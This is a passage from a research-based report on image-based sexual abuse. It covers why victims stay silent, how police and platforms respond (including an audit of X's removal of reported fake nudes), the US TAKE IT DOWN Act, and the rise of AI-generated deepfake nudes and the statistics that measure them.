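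Victims were more likely to fear that the offender would find out when the offender was someone they knew. The odds were about twice as high for a dating partner (1.94), a relative (2.14) or a friend under 18 (1.97), and about three times as high for an acquaintance under 18 (3.14). They were lower for strangers (0.65). A partner or classmate is more likely than a stranger to hear about a complaint, and sees the victim often enough to retaliate in person.

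Current and former partners commit much of the abuse. In 24 of the 31 British cases, the offender was a current or former partner or someone the victim had casually dated. These offenders often have the original image, so many victims try to settle the matter with them directly. One American woman in the ten-country survey deleted the videos from a WhatsApp chat, asked the man to do the same and told him not to show anyone, none of which would appear in a record.

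The people a victim might tell may also be friends of the offender. In the Dutch sextortion study, 851 people who had not experienced sextortion read a short story in which a friend says on the phone that a partner is threatening to share intimate images. When the story made the partner their friend too, readers were more inclined to do nothing and less inclined to support the victim, but also more inclined to confront the partner. The study measured only what readers said they would do. Friends who dislike the offender can also be unhelpful. One British woman's friends and family told her that she had known what he was like and should never have got involved with him.

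### Barriers for particular groups

Men may stay silent because they do not think of themselves as victims. A casual partner secretly filmed Paul, a British man, during sex. Paul remembered posters on the subject in a bar, but they mostly showed teenage girls, and he concluded that the services were not meant for him. When he told people, some said that a white, middle-class man with a powerful job had a duty to stop the offender, and others said that nobody cared about such images any more. A Mexican man in the ten-country survey kept quiet "so as not to be seen as weak".

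Questionnaires about barriers may miss many of men's reasons for staying silent. In the 2026 Dutch study, women reported more barriers than men. Yet across the 81 studies in the NSCR review, women seemed to seek help more often than men, especially from parents and the police, so the number of barriers a person reports does not seem to predict silence. A man who does not see himself as a victim has no reason to tick "embarrassed" or "afraid", but he may tick "no big deal", which boys in the American survey chose more often than girls. The evidence on men is also limited, as they were eight of the 31 British interviewees and about a quarter of the Americans with an undisclosed incident.

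A gay, bisexual or transgender victim who reveals an image may also reveal their sexuality or gender identity, and an offender can threaten to expose both. In the American survey, transgender and other gender-minority respondents were more likely than others to fear the police, the offender, trouble at home and losing their phone. For gay, lesbian and bisexual respondents, only the fear of losing the phone was clearly higher, although Mitchell and colleagues attribute fear of family and police to both groups in their discussion. The phone may matter more to a teenager who knows no other gay people nearby. In the Dutch study, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents reported more barriers than heterosexual respondents.

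Americans from racial or ethnic minorities were less likely than white respondents to cite fear of the police (0.79) or doubt that anyone could help (0.75). They were more likely to say they had not thought of telling anyone (1.43). The regression combines all minorities into one group, so differences between Black and Asian respondents, for example, could cancel out.

### Silence because the harm seemed small

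Some victims say nothing because the abuse hardly affected them. Of the 83 Dutch sextortion victims, 28.4% said that the images did not exist, apparently because some had received a mass email threatening to release them. One 27-year-old man wished the sender luck after receiving an email that claimed to have filmed him watching a nature documentary and demanded bitcoin. In the ten-country survey, 274 victims wrote in their own words about how the abuse had harmed them, if at all, and 74% described no harm. One of them, an Australian man, said that he and some fellow soldiers had been having a laugh.

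Which victims stay silent affects estimates of total harm. In an invented example, 1,000 victims know about their images. The 300 severe cases cause 10 units of harm each and the 700 mild cases cause 1 unit each, so the true total is 3,700. Multiplying the number of reports by the underreporting multiplier gives the right number of cases whichever victims stay silent, but multiplying the harm in those reports gives the wrong total if severe and mild cases are reported at different rates.

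| Who stays silent | Severe cases reported | Mild cases reported | Multiplier | Harm in the reports | Estimated total harm | True total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly victims of mild cases | 150 | 70 | 4.5 | 1,570 | about 7,100 | 3,700 |
| Mostly victims of severe cases | 30 | 210 | 4.2 | 510 | about 2,100 | 3,700 |

If victims stay silent mainly because they saw little harm, the corrected figure is nearly double the true one. If the worst affected stay silent out of fear or hopelessness, the correction misses more than two-fifths of the harm. Young people are more likely to tell someone about severe incidents, which supports the first case. But among the incidents they kept secret, they felt more fear and hopelessness when the offender meant to harm them or several people were responsible, so the silent group also contains many serious cases.

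The number of victims who ticked "no big deal" doesn't show how many serious cases are missing. Victims ticked it for 36.9% of the undisclosed incidents, but many may also have ticked a fear, and the percentages for each reason don't show how many ticked only one. More than half of the young people who had sent an image to someone at least five years older chose "no big deal". Mitchell and colleagues warn that some of them may have been groomed without recognising it, as happened to some of the women Schmidt and colleagues interviewed.

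Others feel harmed but persuade themselves to dismiss it. A 19-year-old in Pijlman and colleagues' study had learned to believe that all girls went through the same thing, and that if she sought help, she might take it from someone who needed it more. A British woman, Sally, felt that "no one really cares unless it was physical instead of cyber".

"Could handle it alone" is also ambiguous. The odds of giving this reason were about half as high when an image or video was involved (odds ratio 0.54). A teenager who has only received a request for a picture can refuse and block the sender, and may be right that she needs no help, but one facing blackmail may be wrong.

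Asking victims about harm separately would be more reliable than inferring it from their reasons for silence. *Persisting Concerns About Image Exposure Among Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Exploitation* (Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues, 2024) examined 189 childhood incidents described by 154 young adults. In 26% of the incidents, respondents were still highly concerned about other people encountering their images. Asking about this concern covers only one kind of harm, but respondents can answer whether or not they ever told anyone about the incident.

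### What stated reasons cannot show

The reasons silent victims often give may not be what kept them silent. Mitchell and colleagues asked only about undisclosed incidents, so their odds ratios compare silent victims with one another. Victims who told someone may have been just as embarrassed.

Pijlman and colleagues compared victims who had sought help with those who had not, and found that the help-seekers reported more barriers. Their explanation is that people meet many of the barriers while looking for help, as they repeat their story to several people, some of whom react badly. The researchers did not ask whether victims had met each barrier before, during or after seeking help, so their data cannot test this explanation.

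NSCR found a similar pattern when it compared 141 of these victims with 133 victims of physical sexual violence. The victims of physical violence reported higher barriers on most measures, yet 65.2% of them had sought help, compared with 38.9% of the image-based abuse victims. The two groups differed in age, and many of the image-based abuse victims had also suffered physical violence. Still, adding up barriers is a poor way to predict who will seek help.

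When Pijlman and colleagues' respondents say that society treats these experiences as normal, some may mean unwanted nude pictures. Only 48.8% had experienced the taking, sharing or threatened sharing of images without consent, while 92.6% had experienced harassment such as unwanted nude pictures.

The reasons people give in surveys depend on the options offered. One American survey of adults offered only embarrassment or shame, fear, lack of time, "it didn't bother me" and "other". Mitchell and colleagues' longer list leaves out not knowing the law, protecting a partner and not feeling entitled to call oneself a victim. Interviews bring out such reasons but can't show how common they are, and the most ashamed victims are probably the least likely to volunteer.

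Some of the smaller differences in the American survey may be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues tested 22 characteristics against each of nine reasons, and about ten of those 198 tests would look significant by chance alone. The large ratios, such as the one for girls and trouble at home, are safe from this problem, but the borderline results need repeating in another sample.

Hindsight may also have changed how respondents explain their silence. NSCR recommends following victims over time. Researchers could ask them at intervals what was keeping them silent and then see who later told someone.

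## What happens when victims do report?

Victims who report image-based abuse often get little help. In 2025, 76% of clients who told the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline that they had been to the police described a bad experience. In a 2024 test, the social network X removed none of the 25 fake nudes that researchers had reported as non-consensual. Victims who expect such responses are probably less likely to report, though how much less is uncertain.

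In the ten-country survey, Umbach and colleagues found that victims rated every action they took unhelpful more often than helpful. Only victims who did something gave ratings, so we can't tell from the survey whether those who did nothing because they expected no help were right. "Unhelpful" can also describe very different outcomes, since a friend may listen kindly and still be unable to get a video taken down.

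### Going to the police

The Helpline's figure comes from 320 clients who said they had already reported to the police, 244 of whom called the experience negative. Mortimer reports that they complained of unsympathetic officers, inaction and victim-blaming language.

The 76% probably overstates how often the police handle these cases badly, because victims whose cases went well have less need of a helpline. If half of all victims who went to the police had a bad experience, and those victims were three times as likely as the others to contact the Helpline afterwards, 75% of the clients who had been to the police would describe a bad experience, close to the Helpline's figure. But other evidence also suggests that the police often handle these cases badly. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which fewer than 30% of adults who had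 reported such images to the police found it helpful.

Li and colleagues interviewed 13 American victims, one of whom had nude photos stolen when a Snapchat account was breached. The local officer could not help, and pointed out that the victim had taken the photos and put them on Snapchat. Many victims already blame themselves in this way, and anyone who hears the story from a friend learns to expect the same response from the police.

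Victims and the police may also want different things. Mortimer writes that many people simply want their images off the internet so that they can move on. Li and colleagues' interviewees found that schools and police concentrated on punishing the offender and did little to contain the images. A video can stay online even when the officer is kind and competent and the offender goes to prison.

### A test of X's report forms

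Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how X handles reports by posting fake nudes and reporting them. They posted their paper, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, in 2024, and it was due to appear at the computing conference CSCW in October 2026.

The researchers used an AI model to make nude images of five women who do not exist. They ran each face through facial-recognition software and reverse-image searches to check that it did not resemble a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts, with hashtags such as #porn. They waited at least ten days to see whether X would remove the images unprompted, then reported them in the names of the fictional women.

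The reports for five of the accounts stated that the woman owned the copyright in the photo, and the reports for the other five stated that the photo showed her. All of them added that she did not consent to the posting and wanted the image removed immediately. Copyright reports fall under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that requires platforms to act promptly on valid notices. Reports of non-consensual nudity fell only under X's own rules, in which X promised to suspend the original poster permanently. The team watched the posts for 21 days.

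| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, average 20.3 | – |
| Average views per image | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| What happened to the five posting accounts | All temporarily suspended | No penalty and no notice |
| Information that only this form required | Street address, link to the original, legal declaration | Official identity document |

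The same five pictures appeared in both groups, so differences between images cannot explain the result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even with only 50 images. X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches, removing all the images of one fictional woman within minutes of each other. If it made one decision per woman, it removed five out of five in the copyright group and none out of five in the other. Chance alone would produce a split this complete less than 1% of the time.

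The batches matter more for estimating how often X ignored such reports in general. If X decided each of the 25 nudity reports separately, the true removal rate was probably below 14%. If it made only five decisions, the rate could have been as high as about 50%.

The test may be flawed because X's nudity form asked for an identity document, and fictional women have no genuine ones. If X set the reports aside because it couldn't verify who filed them, a real victim who sent a passport scan might have had more success. That would not explain why X didn't reply or contact the posters, and many real victims are unwilling to upload identity documents.

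The audit covers one platform, X, in 2024, and used images of young white women that almost nobody saw. A real image may carry the victim's name and spread quickly, so moderators could act faster, or the image might reach other sites before they remove it. X also allows consensual adult nudity, so its moderators must decide whether the person shown consented, which isn't necessary on a site that bans all nudity.

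Copyright complaints are a poor substitute for a working form for reporting nudity. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can file a complaint about a selfie but not about a video that her partner secretly filmed. X also gives the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image, who may be the man she is trying to avoid.

The Helpline gets much better results. It reported about 25,000 images for removal in 2025, including images from cases that began earlier, and more than 94% had come down by the time of its annual report. This is consistent with the audit, because the Helpline's figure covers many sites and has no three-week limit. Its staff also know how each site works, unlike a victim filling in a form for the first time. *Non-consensual intimate image distribution*, a study of the Helpline's data, found that knowing how to navigate different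 types of platform was important for getting images removed.

### Reporting as a second harm

Li and colleagues interviewed their 13 participants between April and August 2025, for an average of 106 minutes each. They recruited through Instagram advertisements, university mailing lists, an advocacy organisation and social media accounts that survivors follow, and they sought out people who had dealt with several platforms, so difficult cases are probably over-represented.

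The researchers analysed the interviews using the concept of institutional betrayal, in which an institution makes a trauma worse by how it responds or by failing to respond. Psychologists developed the concept for institutions such as universities and the armed forces. Li and colleagues argue that it also fits platforms because victims depend on them in the same way, as only the platform can take the image down or ban the person who posted it.

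Some victims had trouble even completing a report. One participant's abuser had stolen erotic photos, used them in a fake Instagram account and set up a website soliciting sex in the participant's name. The reporting form allowed only one category, so the participant searched online for whether impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content was most likely to get a response. Another had blocked and then unblocked a man who was threatening her, after which Reddit would not let her report him. A third had to find their stolen photos on an abusive site and take screenshots as evidence, then repeat this five times when reports failed or the images reappeared.

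Many reports got no response, or one that came too late to matter. Tumblr left one woman's photo up for two weeks, and by then other sites had copied it. Instagram told another woman that accounts that sent her insults and used her nude photos as a profile picture did not break its rules. The fake account in the impersonation case was eventually suspended for three days.

In the clearest example of punishment, a girl on the chat service Discord reported a man for offering her money for sexual images. Moderators banned her for several days for "teen self-endangerment". When she later reported abuse to Reddit, she left out some of what had happened because she feared another ban. Her fear is much like a teenager's worry that a parent will take away her phone if she tells them, but this girl had already been banned once.

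Some participants stopped reporting altogether. One had expected little from the start because Facebook had handled reports of phishing scams badly and Instagram had left up racist comments. This is direct evidence that the response victims expect influences whether they report, and that they may base that expectation on reports unrelated to intimate images. But Li and colleagues chose only people who had at least begun to report, so their study cannot show how common it is for victims to give up before opening a form.

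Some cases went better. Three of the 13 participants were able to stop reporting within about a day. All three had been under 18 when the abuse happened, and platforms have stronger legal reasons to remove sexual images of children, though two other participants who had been minors needed several months. A teenage volunteer moderator on Discord removed one abuser within hours. Participants also valued simple acknowledgement. One appreciated emails that confirmed a request had arrived and listed which pages had come down, even when the request was refused, because they showed where to try again.

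A poor response does not always reduce the number of reports, because some victims report repeatedly. The victim of the fake Instagram account reported it every day and asked more than ten friends to do the same. Another participant filled in the same removal form four to six times. Suppose that 100 people find images of themselves on each of two sites. On the site that responds within a day, 40 people report once each. On the site that ignores reports, only 15 people report, but each does so six times, for a total of 90 reports. The second site therefore receives more reports from fewer victims.

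### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Li told the University of Michigan's news service that the audit showed that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). The TAKE IT DOWN Act now puts legal pressure on platforms to remove intimate images as well. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove a reported image within 48 hours, and they must also remove any identical copies they know of. The duty covers real images, altered images and AI fakes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it.

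The duty to remove copies addresses a weakness that the audit team found in preliminary tests in 2024. When the team reported one copy of an image to X, a second copy stayed up, even if the same account had posted both. But the Act covers only identical copies, so a cropped or edited version may need a new request.

A valid request does not have to include an identity document, and one adult site's removal notice, Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, does not ask for one. This removes one deterrent, though the victim still has to sign the request and give contact details. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and send the victim updates, which is close to what Li and colleagues' participants wanted.

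A victim can complain to the FTC at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if a platform has no process for requesting removal, or if the image is still up 48 hours after a request. The victim reports on the form which platform is involved, where the image is and what happened when they tried to have it removed. One complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform. The FTC cannot remove images itself, so a complaint may lead to a penalty for the platform without speeding up the removal.

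The maximum civil penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is $53,088 per violation. If the FTC treated each ignored removal request as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 could owe up to $5.3 million. A copyright holder can sue a platform that ignores a valid notice, but the Act gives victims no right to sue, so whether it works as well as copyright law will depend on enforcement by the FTC.

The FTC began with reminders and warnings, writing to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others the week before the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). On 20 May it warned 12 nudify websites, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reports. In the FTC's (2026) letter template, the head of its consumer protection bureau told each site that it appeared to have no way for people to request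 removal. He gave the site 48 hours to contact the agency, but said the letter was not a formal finding that the site had broken the law.

These letters may help settle which services the Act covers. It applies to services that mainly host users' content, and to those that publish or make available non-consensual intimate images as part of their regular business. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether this definition includes AI companies whose tools make such images but do not host them for others. FTC staff evidently think the Act covers at least some nudify sites, though a court could disagree.

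By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have announced a case against any platform for failing to remove images. In October the FTC (2026) brought a case unrelated to the removal duty, against a company that sold help to sextortion victims. It alleged that the company had misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court temporarily halted the company's activities. The case shows another risk of seeking help, since a frightened victim who avoids the police may pay someone who can do nothing.

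In September 2026, a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison under the Take It Down Act. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes this as the first sentencing under the law. His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone might receive for posting a single fake.

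Outsiders cannot easily judge how well platforms are complying. Harlan and colleagues note that the Act does not require platforms to include these images in their transparency reports, so a platform need not publish how many requests it received or how many it met within 48 hours. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to publish these figures voluntarily on the day the duty took effect. Complaints to the FTC cannot replace the figures, because they come only from victims who made a request, waited two days and were willing to fill in a second form.

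In a review published in June 2026, Harlan and colleagues examined the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. They found the systems inconsistent and burdensome, and most platforms left a reported image visible while deciding what to do. They studied the forms and policies but did not submit test reports, so they could not measure how quickly images come down. Repeating the audit of X under the new law would show whether the platform now removes images within 48 hours.

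The Act also has limits that better compliance would not remove. Only the person shown, or someone they have authorised, can make a valid request, so a friend who finds an image cannot trigger the 48-hour removal deadline for a victim who doesn't know about it. Umbach and colleagues suggest letting more people report, but acknowledge that abusers might exploit such a rule. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* adds that many fake nudes circulate as disappearing messages in private groups that victims cannot enter, or on sites unlikely to take removal seriously.

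Faster removal also puts lawful images at risk. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs an American helpline for victims, warns that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. Platforms face a penalty for leaving an image up but none for taking one down, so they have a reason to remove anything someone complains about. That should help real victims, but it could hurt sex workers and others who post their own images. False complaints would also inflate any count of removal requests.

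### Do easier channels raise reporting?

On 25 February 2026, England and Wales introduced an online service for reporting to the police, with routes specifically for image-based abuse. The National Police Chiefs' Council announced it in *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026). The service also gives advice on removing images, preventing new uploads and preserving evidence, and connects victims to the Revenge Porn Helpline for support. Mortimer, who runs the Helpline's support services, said it would help people who do not want to speak on the phone.

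The service addresses several known reasons why victims don't report. They can describe what happened in writing, without watching an officer's reaction, and get help removing the images at the same time. Claire Hammond, a senior police officer working on violence against women, said victims often suffer in silence because they fear that nobody will take them seriously. An online form doesn't remove that fear if the officer who reads it does nothing.

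The announcement gives no usage figures, and a rise in police reports during 2026 would be hard to interpret because the offence of making a fake intimate image of an adult came into force in the same month. The police expected that law, along with growing awareness, to bring in more reports. A fairer test would compare reports of real images being shared, which was already a crime, in England and Wales with those in Scotland, before and after February 2026. If reports rose faster in England and Wales, the new service would be a likely cause.

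Use of the Helpline's chatbot suggests that many people want help without having to talk to a person. Before the chatbot launched in 2022, 60% of enquiries to the Helpline and a sister service arrived in the evening or at weekends, when nobody was on duty. In 2025 the chatbot had more than four times as many sessions as there were direct contacts by phone or email. But one person can open several sessions, and reading advice from a chatbot is not a report. Some people may also have used the chatbot instead of phoning, so the number of sessions does not show that these people would otherwise have stayed silent.

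Other tools aim to make the report easier to write. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (Falduti and Radu, 2025) describes a chatbot that asks short questions in the victim's language and turns the answers into a draft report for both the police and the platform. It does not ask for the victim's name, which the victim adds before sending the draft. Two experts with legal backgrounds and a police officer all strongly agreed that the chatbot collected enough information to begin a case. No victims took part in the pilot, so it cannot show whether the chatbot would lead more victims to report.

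There is even less evidence for non-punitive channels. The girl banned by Discord's moderators told Reddit less than she otherwise would have, which suggests that punishment deters honest reporting, but this is only one case. She wanted to talk to an anonymous adult who had no connection with her parents. A platform could test non-punitive reporting by promising a random half of its teenage users that reporting abuse will never get them banned, then comparing how many in each half report and how much they disclose.

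## What changes when the image is made with AI?

An abuser who uses AI needs only an ordinary photo of the victim. The victim may never have taken or sent an intimate picture, and may never learn that the fake exists. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline logged 63 reports of shared synthetic images in 2025, and its manager believes that most victims do not know about the images. From surveys in 11 countries, UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, counting only children who knew it had happened.

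### An ordinary photo is enough

Abuse involving a real image often starts with something the victim took part in. A woman who sent a picture to a boyfriend knows that he has it, and may start to worry when they split up. Someone who secretly films a woman has to get a camera into the room, where she might find it. But if a stranger puts a woman's holiday photo through a nudify tool, nothing happens that she could notice.

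IWF's *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026) warns that offenders are turning openly available pictures of children into realistic sexual images. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a student who used a teacher's wedding family photos for a fake social media account and posted deepfake sexual images of her there. It also describes a Telegram room with more than 220,000 participants, where a bot produced a sexual image within five to seven seconds of receiving a woman's photo.

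The person who makes the image may not know the victim. In a 2021 South Korean case, a middle school pupil commissioned a fake sexual image of two 15-year-old girls from someone online. The two people who knew about the image, the pupil and the maker, had no reason to tell the girls.

There is little sign so far that victims of AI-made images speak up more easily than other victims, even though a victim who never took or sent a picture has nothing to confess to her parents. In the American survey of childhood abuse, embarrassment was a more common reason for silence when someone had taken or made the image without consent, although that group includes secret filming as well as fakes. In Thorn's small survey, many deepfake victims had told nobody offline.

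AI makes less difference to some other offences. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on police investigations, finds that it barely changes cyberflashing, which is sending someone a sexual image they did not ask for. The recipient still knows about the offence at once. But an offender could send a synthetic image instead of one of himself, and investigators could then no longer use the picture to link his cases.

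### Victims who never find out

The Helpline received 63 reports of synthetic images in 2025, up from 58 in 2024. Direct contacts by phone and email also grew, to 4,390, so synthetic images accounted for about 1.4% of them in both years. Mortimer's annual report attributes the low numbers partly to victims not knowing about the images. In an interview with Forensic Focus, *Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL*, she called this the main reason and said the "vast majority" of victims were unaware.

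This is her judgement rather than a measurement, because the Helpline hears only from people who know the images exist. Studies of the places where people request and trade such images offer some independent support.

The most direct evidence comes from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request sexual material. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* analyzed a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads there between November 2024 and September 2025. In 86.1% of them, the user asked for a synthetic sexual image of a real person. Most requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The researchers read only the posts' text, not their pictures, so they may have misjudged some.

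The board had 42,234 threads in those 48 weeks, so the sample implies about 36,000 requests, or some 760 a week. Nobody knows how many of the people shown live in Britain. If one request in a hundred concerned a British woman and led to an image, this one board would have produced about 360 such images in less than a year, nearly six times the Helpline's count. But several of those images could show the same woman, and many requests may not have produced an image.

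*It Takes a Forum* found that most requests went unanswered in a different 4chan community. It used software to classify 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a long-running series of threads about making such images. Of 17,702 requests for an image, only 62 received one in reply. But users posted far more images than anyone had asked for, and the software labelled 111,470 comments as sharing content. Counting requests can therefore overstate or understate the number of images.

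The targets differed too. Among requests whose target the software could identify, 6,098 were about celebrities and 190 were about private people. Users of these threads often make images themselves with LoRAs, small add-on files that let an image model reproduce a particular face. A LoRA can work with as few as 20 training pictures, which are easier to find for an actress than for a coworker. The study counted 156 of these files, covering 141 female celebrities. On the request board, a user can instead supply a photo of someone he knows and have a stranger make the image.

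Few victims would find these images by searching for themselves. 4chan soon deletes its threads, although outside archives keep copies. Website A, one of the two other sites in the *Resilient* study, shows its deepfake section only to registered users. Mortimer told Forensic Focus that many forums known for sharing intimate images had moved behind logins and paywalls. Some 4chan users move to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, to swap material they think is too extreme for a public thread. One said he did so because he believed the law did not cover it.

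Victims who do find out can do so by chance. In one of the South Korean cases, a teacher was looking through the phone of a student who had secretly taken photos up other teachers' skirts, and found deepfake sexual images of herself. The teacher might never have known about them if the student had not been caught for something else.

Activity in these communities grew during 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, announced its closure. The *Resilient* study estimated what would have happened on three other sites without these events. For each site, it combined other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the events, then compared the two afterwards.

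Website A had about 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than the comparison predicted. The request board, which averaged roughly 10,300 posts a week, had about 3,300 more than predicted. The 4chan result is weaker because there were few comparison sections and the site was offline for 11 days in April. On Website A the rise began in March, before the vote, so the study cannot show that the law or the closure caused it. None of the three sites had a lasting fall in activity.

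### When the victim finds out quickly

Whether a victim learns of a fake depends largely on what its maker wants. A man who makes one for himself or his friends gains nothing by telling her. Someone who wants to humiliate her or take her money has to show it to her or to people she knows.

In extortion, the victim often learns of the image from the offender. IWF analysts have seen criminals fake pictures of children who never sent one, and in these cases the child may see the picture before anyone else does.

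Images also spread quickly through schools. *It Takes a Forum* cites a count of nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where pupils have used nudify tools on classmates since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case. Once one girl or teacher finds out, the school can tell the other victims, so dozens can learn of the images from one discovery. A young woman from Montenegro quoted in UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) found out during a school break, when she opened a picture from a fake Instagram profile and saw her head on another person's body.

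Public posts can reach the victim almost as fast. Anyone following a public thread on X can see a sexualised edit Grok has just produced and alert the woman in it. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026) reports that Narinder Kaur, a British broadcaster, says more than 20 pornographic deepfakes of her have circulated on X despite her repeated reports to the police.

A famous victim is more likely to be told that fakes of her exist, but she may not know how many there are or where they are. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that prosecutors found sexual images of 1,200 people on the sites they took over in September.

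As a result, victims can mostly report only cases in which the offender was careless or wanted an audience that included them. Fakes that people make for private use or trade among strangers are largely missing from reports.

### What children report

Children's reports show a different pattern from the Helpline's. In 2025, Report Remove received 397 reports of images believed to be faked, 21% of all its reports that year. In the first half of 2026 it received 420, IWF announced in August.

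| | Revenge Porn Helpline | Report Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults in the UK | Under-18s in the UK |
| What it counts | Reports of shared synthetic sexual images | Reports with at least one image the child believes is faked |
| 2024 | 58 | Children could not flag fakes |
| 2025 | 63 | 397, of which 221 included illegal imagery |
| January to June 2026 | No figure yet | 420, of which 268 included illegal imagery |

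In 2025, children sent Report Remove six times as many reports of fakes as adults sent the Helpline, although there are far fewer children than adults. Extortion is probably one reason. Of the 1,175 reports on which IWF took action in 2025, 34% mentioned extortion, and boys made 98% of those. IWF's count of "sextortion" reports for the first half of 2026 has passed the total for 2025, which fits this explanation. However, IWF does not say how many of the faked images came from extortionists, so the link is an inference.

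A child can complete a Report Remove form at any hour without giving a name, whereas an adult has to phone or write to the Helpline. Report Remove also accepts images that nobody has posted yet. The total number of reports rose by 66% in 2025, and IWF thinks publicity in schools and by the police contributed.

Children could not flag fakes before 2025, so the number of such reports in 2024 is unknown. If the 397 reports were spread evenly over 2025, about 199 came in each half, and 420 would be roughly double that. If most came late in the year, as more children noticed the option, the real increase is smaller.

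The label depends on what the child says, and IWF's analysts check whether an image is illegal, not how someone made it. A child who is ashamed of sending a real picture could call it fake, and another could fail to notice that a real picture had been subtly edited. The figure is best read as the number of reports in which a child said an image was fake.

### Telling whether an image is AI, and being believed

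Victims can usually tell that a nude picture of them is fake because they know whether they ever posed for one, though they may be less sure if it could have come from a hidden camera. A convincing fake can still deceive other people. Women interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) said that many people believed manipulated images and that this delayed the response to the harm. One, who works for a charity, said most people she met did not know such images could exist. Another could not tell whether pictures she saw online were edited and knew of no tool for checking. A victim may therefore have to persuade her family that a picture is fake before she can ask them for help.

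If people do accept that the image is fake, they may take it less seriously. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) used the ten-country survey to ask adults which acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Secretly filming someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of an ordinary person, and sharing a real image without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake. Respondents still leaned towards making all of these acts crimes, and most strongly disagreed that people shouldn't get upset about a fake of themselves. Someone who dismisses a victim's complaint because the image is "not real" is therefore probably in the minority, but that person may be the officer or parent she has turned to.

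Uncertainty about whether AI was involved also affects surveys. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Before turning 18, 6.4% had had sexual images shared without their consent, and 26.0% of those said that AI was involved. That is about 30 people (1.7% of all respondents), so the 26.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%. The researchers counted "I don't know" answers as cases without AI, and they expect the true share to be higher.

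Among victims, 26.6% of boys and 9.0% of girls said that AI had played a part. These percentages also cover adults soliciting children online, where an offender might use AI to disguise a face or voice. Because girls were victims more often overall, the gap is smaller among all respondents, at about 2.8% of boys and 1.7% of girls. In the Helpline's removals and the online communities, however, women are the main targets. One possible explanation is that extortionists show boys the fakes, while classmates keep the fakes of girls to themselves. The survey had no question about how victims found out, so its data cannot be used to test this.

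### What surveys can and cannot add

Surveys find victims who never contacted any service. According to UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), as many as one child in 25 in some of the countries surveyed said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The estimate comes from a project with the child-protection network ECPAT International and INTERPOL, in which interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries.

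The researchers reached 1.2 million by multiplying the percentage of interviewed children who said yes in each country by the number of children of that age who use the internet there, then adding up the results. In an invented country with 10 million children aged 12 to 17, 80% of them online, 30 yes answers in a sample of 1,000 would give an estimate of 10,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.03 = 240,000. Each yes represents 8,000 children, so five careless yes answers would add 40,000 to the estimate. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 160,000 to 340,000.

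The total depends heavily on the largest countries. A later report from the same project, *Through Children's Eyes*, puts the number at over 1.1 million children in nine countries. The earlier figure of 1.2 million covered two more countries, so the difference does not show a decline. The nine include Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan as well as Montenegro, and each had a sample of about 1,000, so answers from a few thousand children in three countries determine most of the total.

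UNICEF Innocenti also found that, across 21 countries, fewer than 1% of cases of technology-facilitated abuse reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. If the same were true of deepfakes and each child had one case, there would have been fewer than 11,000 reports for the 1.1 million children.

The best-known figures for adults are now dated. In May and June 2023, 1.2% of adults in the ten-country survey said that someone had made a deepfake pornographic video of them since they turned 18, and 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share one. The question covered only videos, not the still pictures that most people now associate with nudify tools. Umbach and colleagues found a higher rate, 8.0%, for digital alteration of any kind, which includes still pictures and ordinary photo editing.

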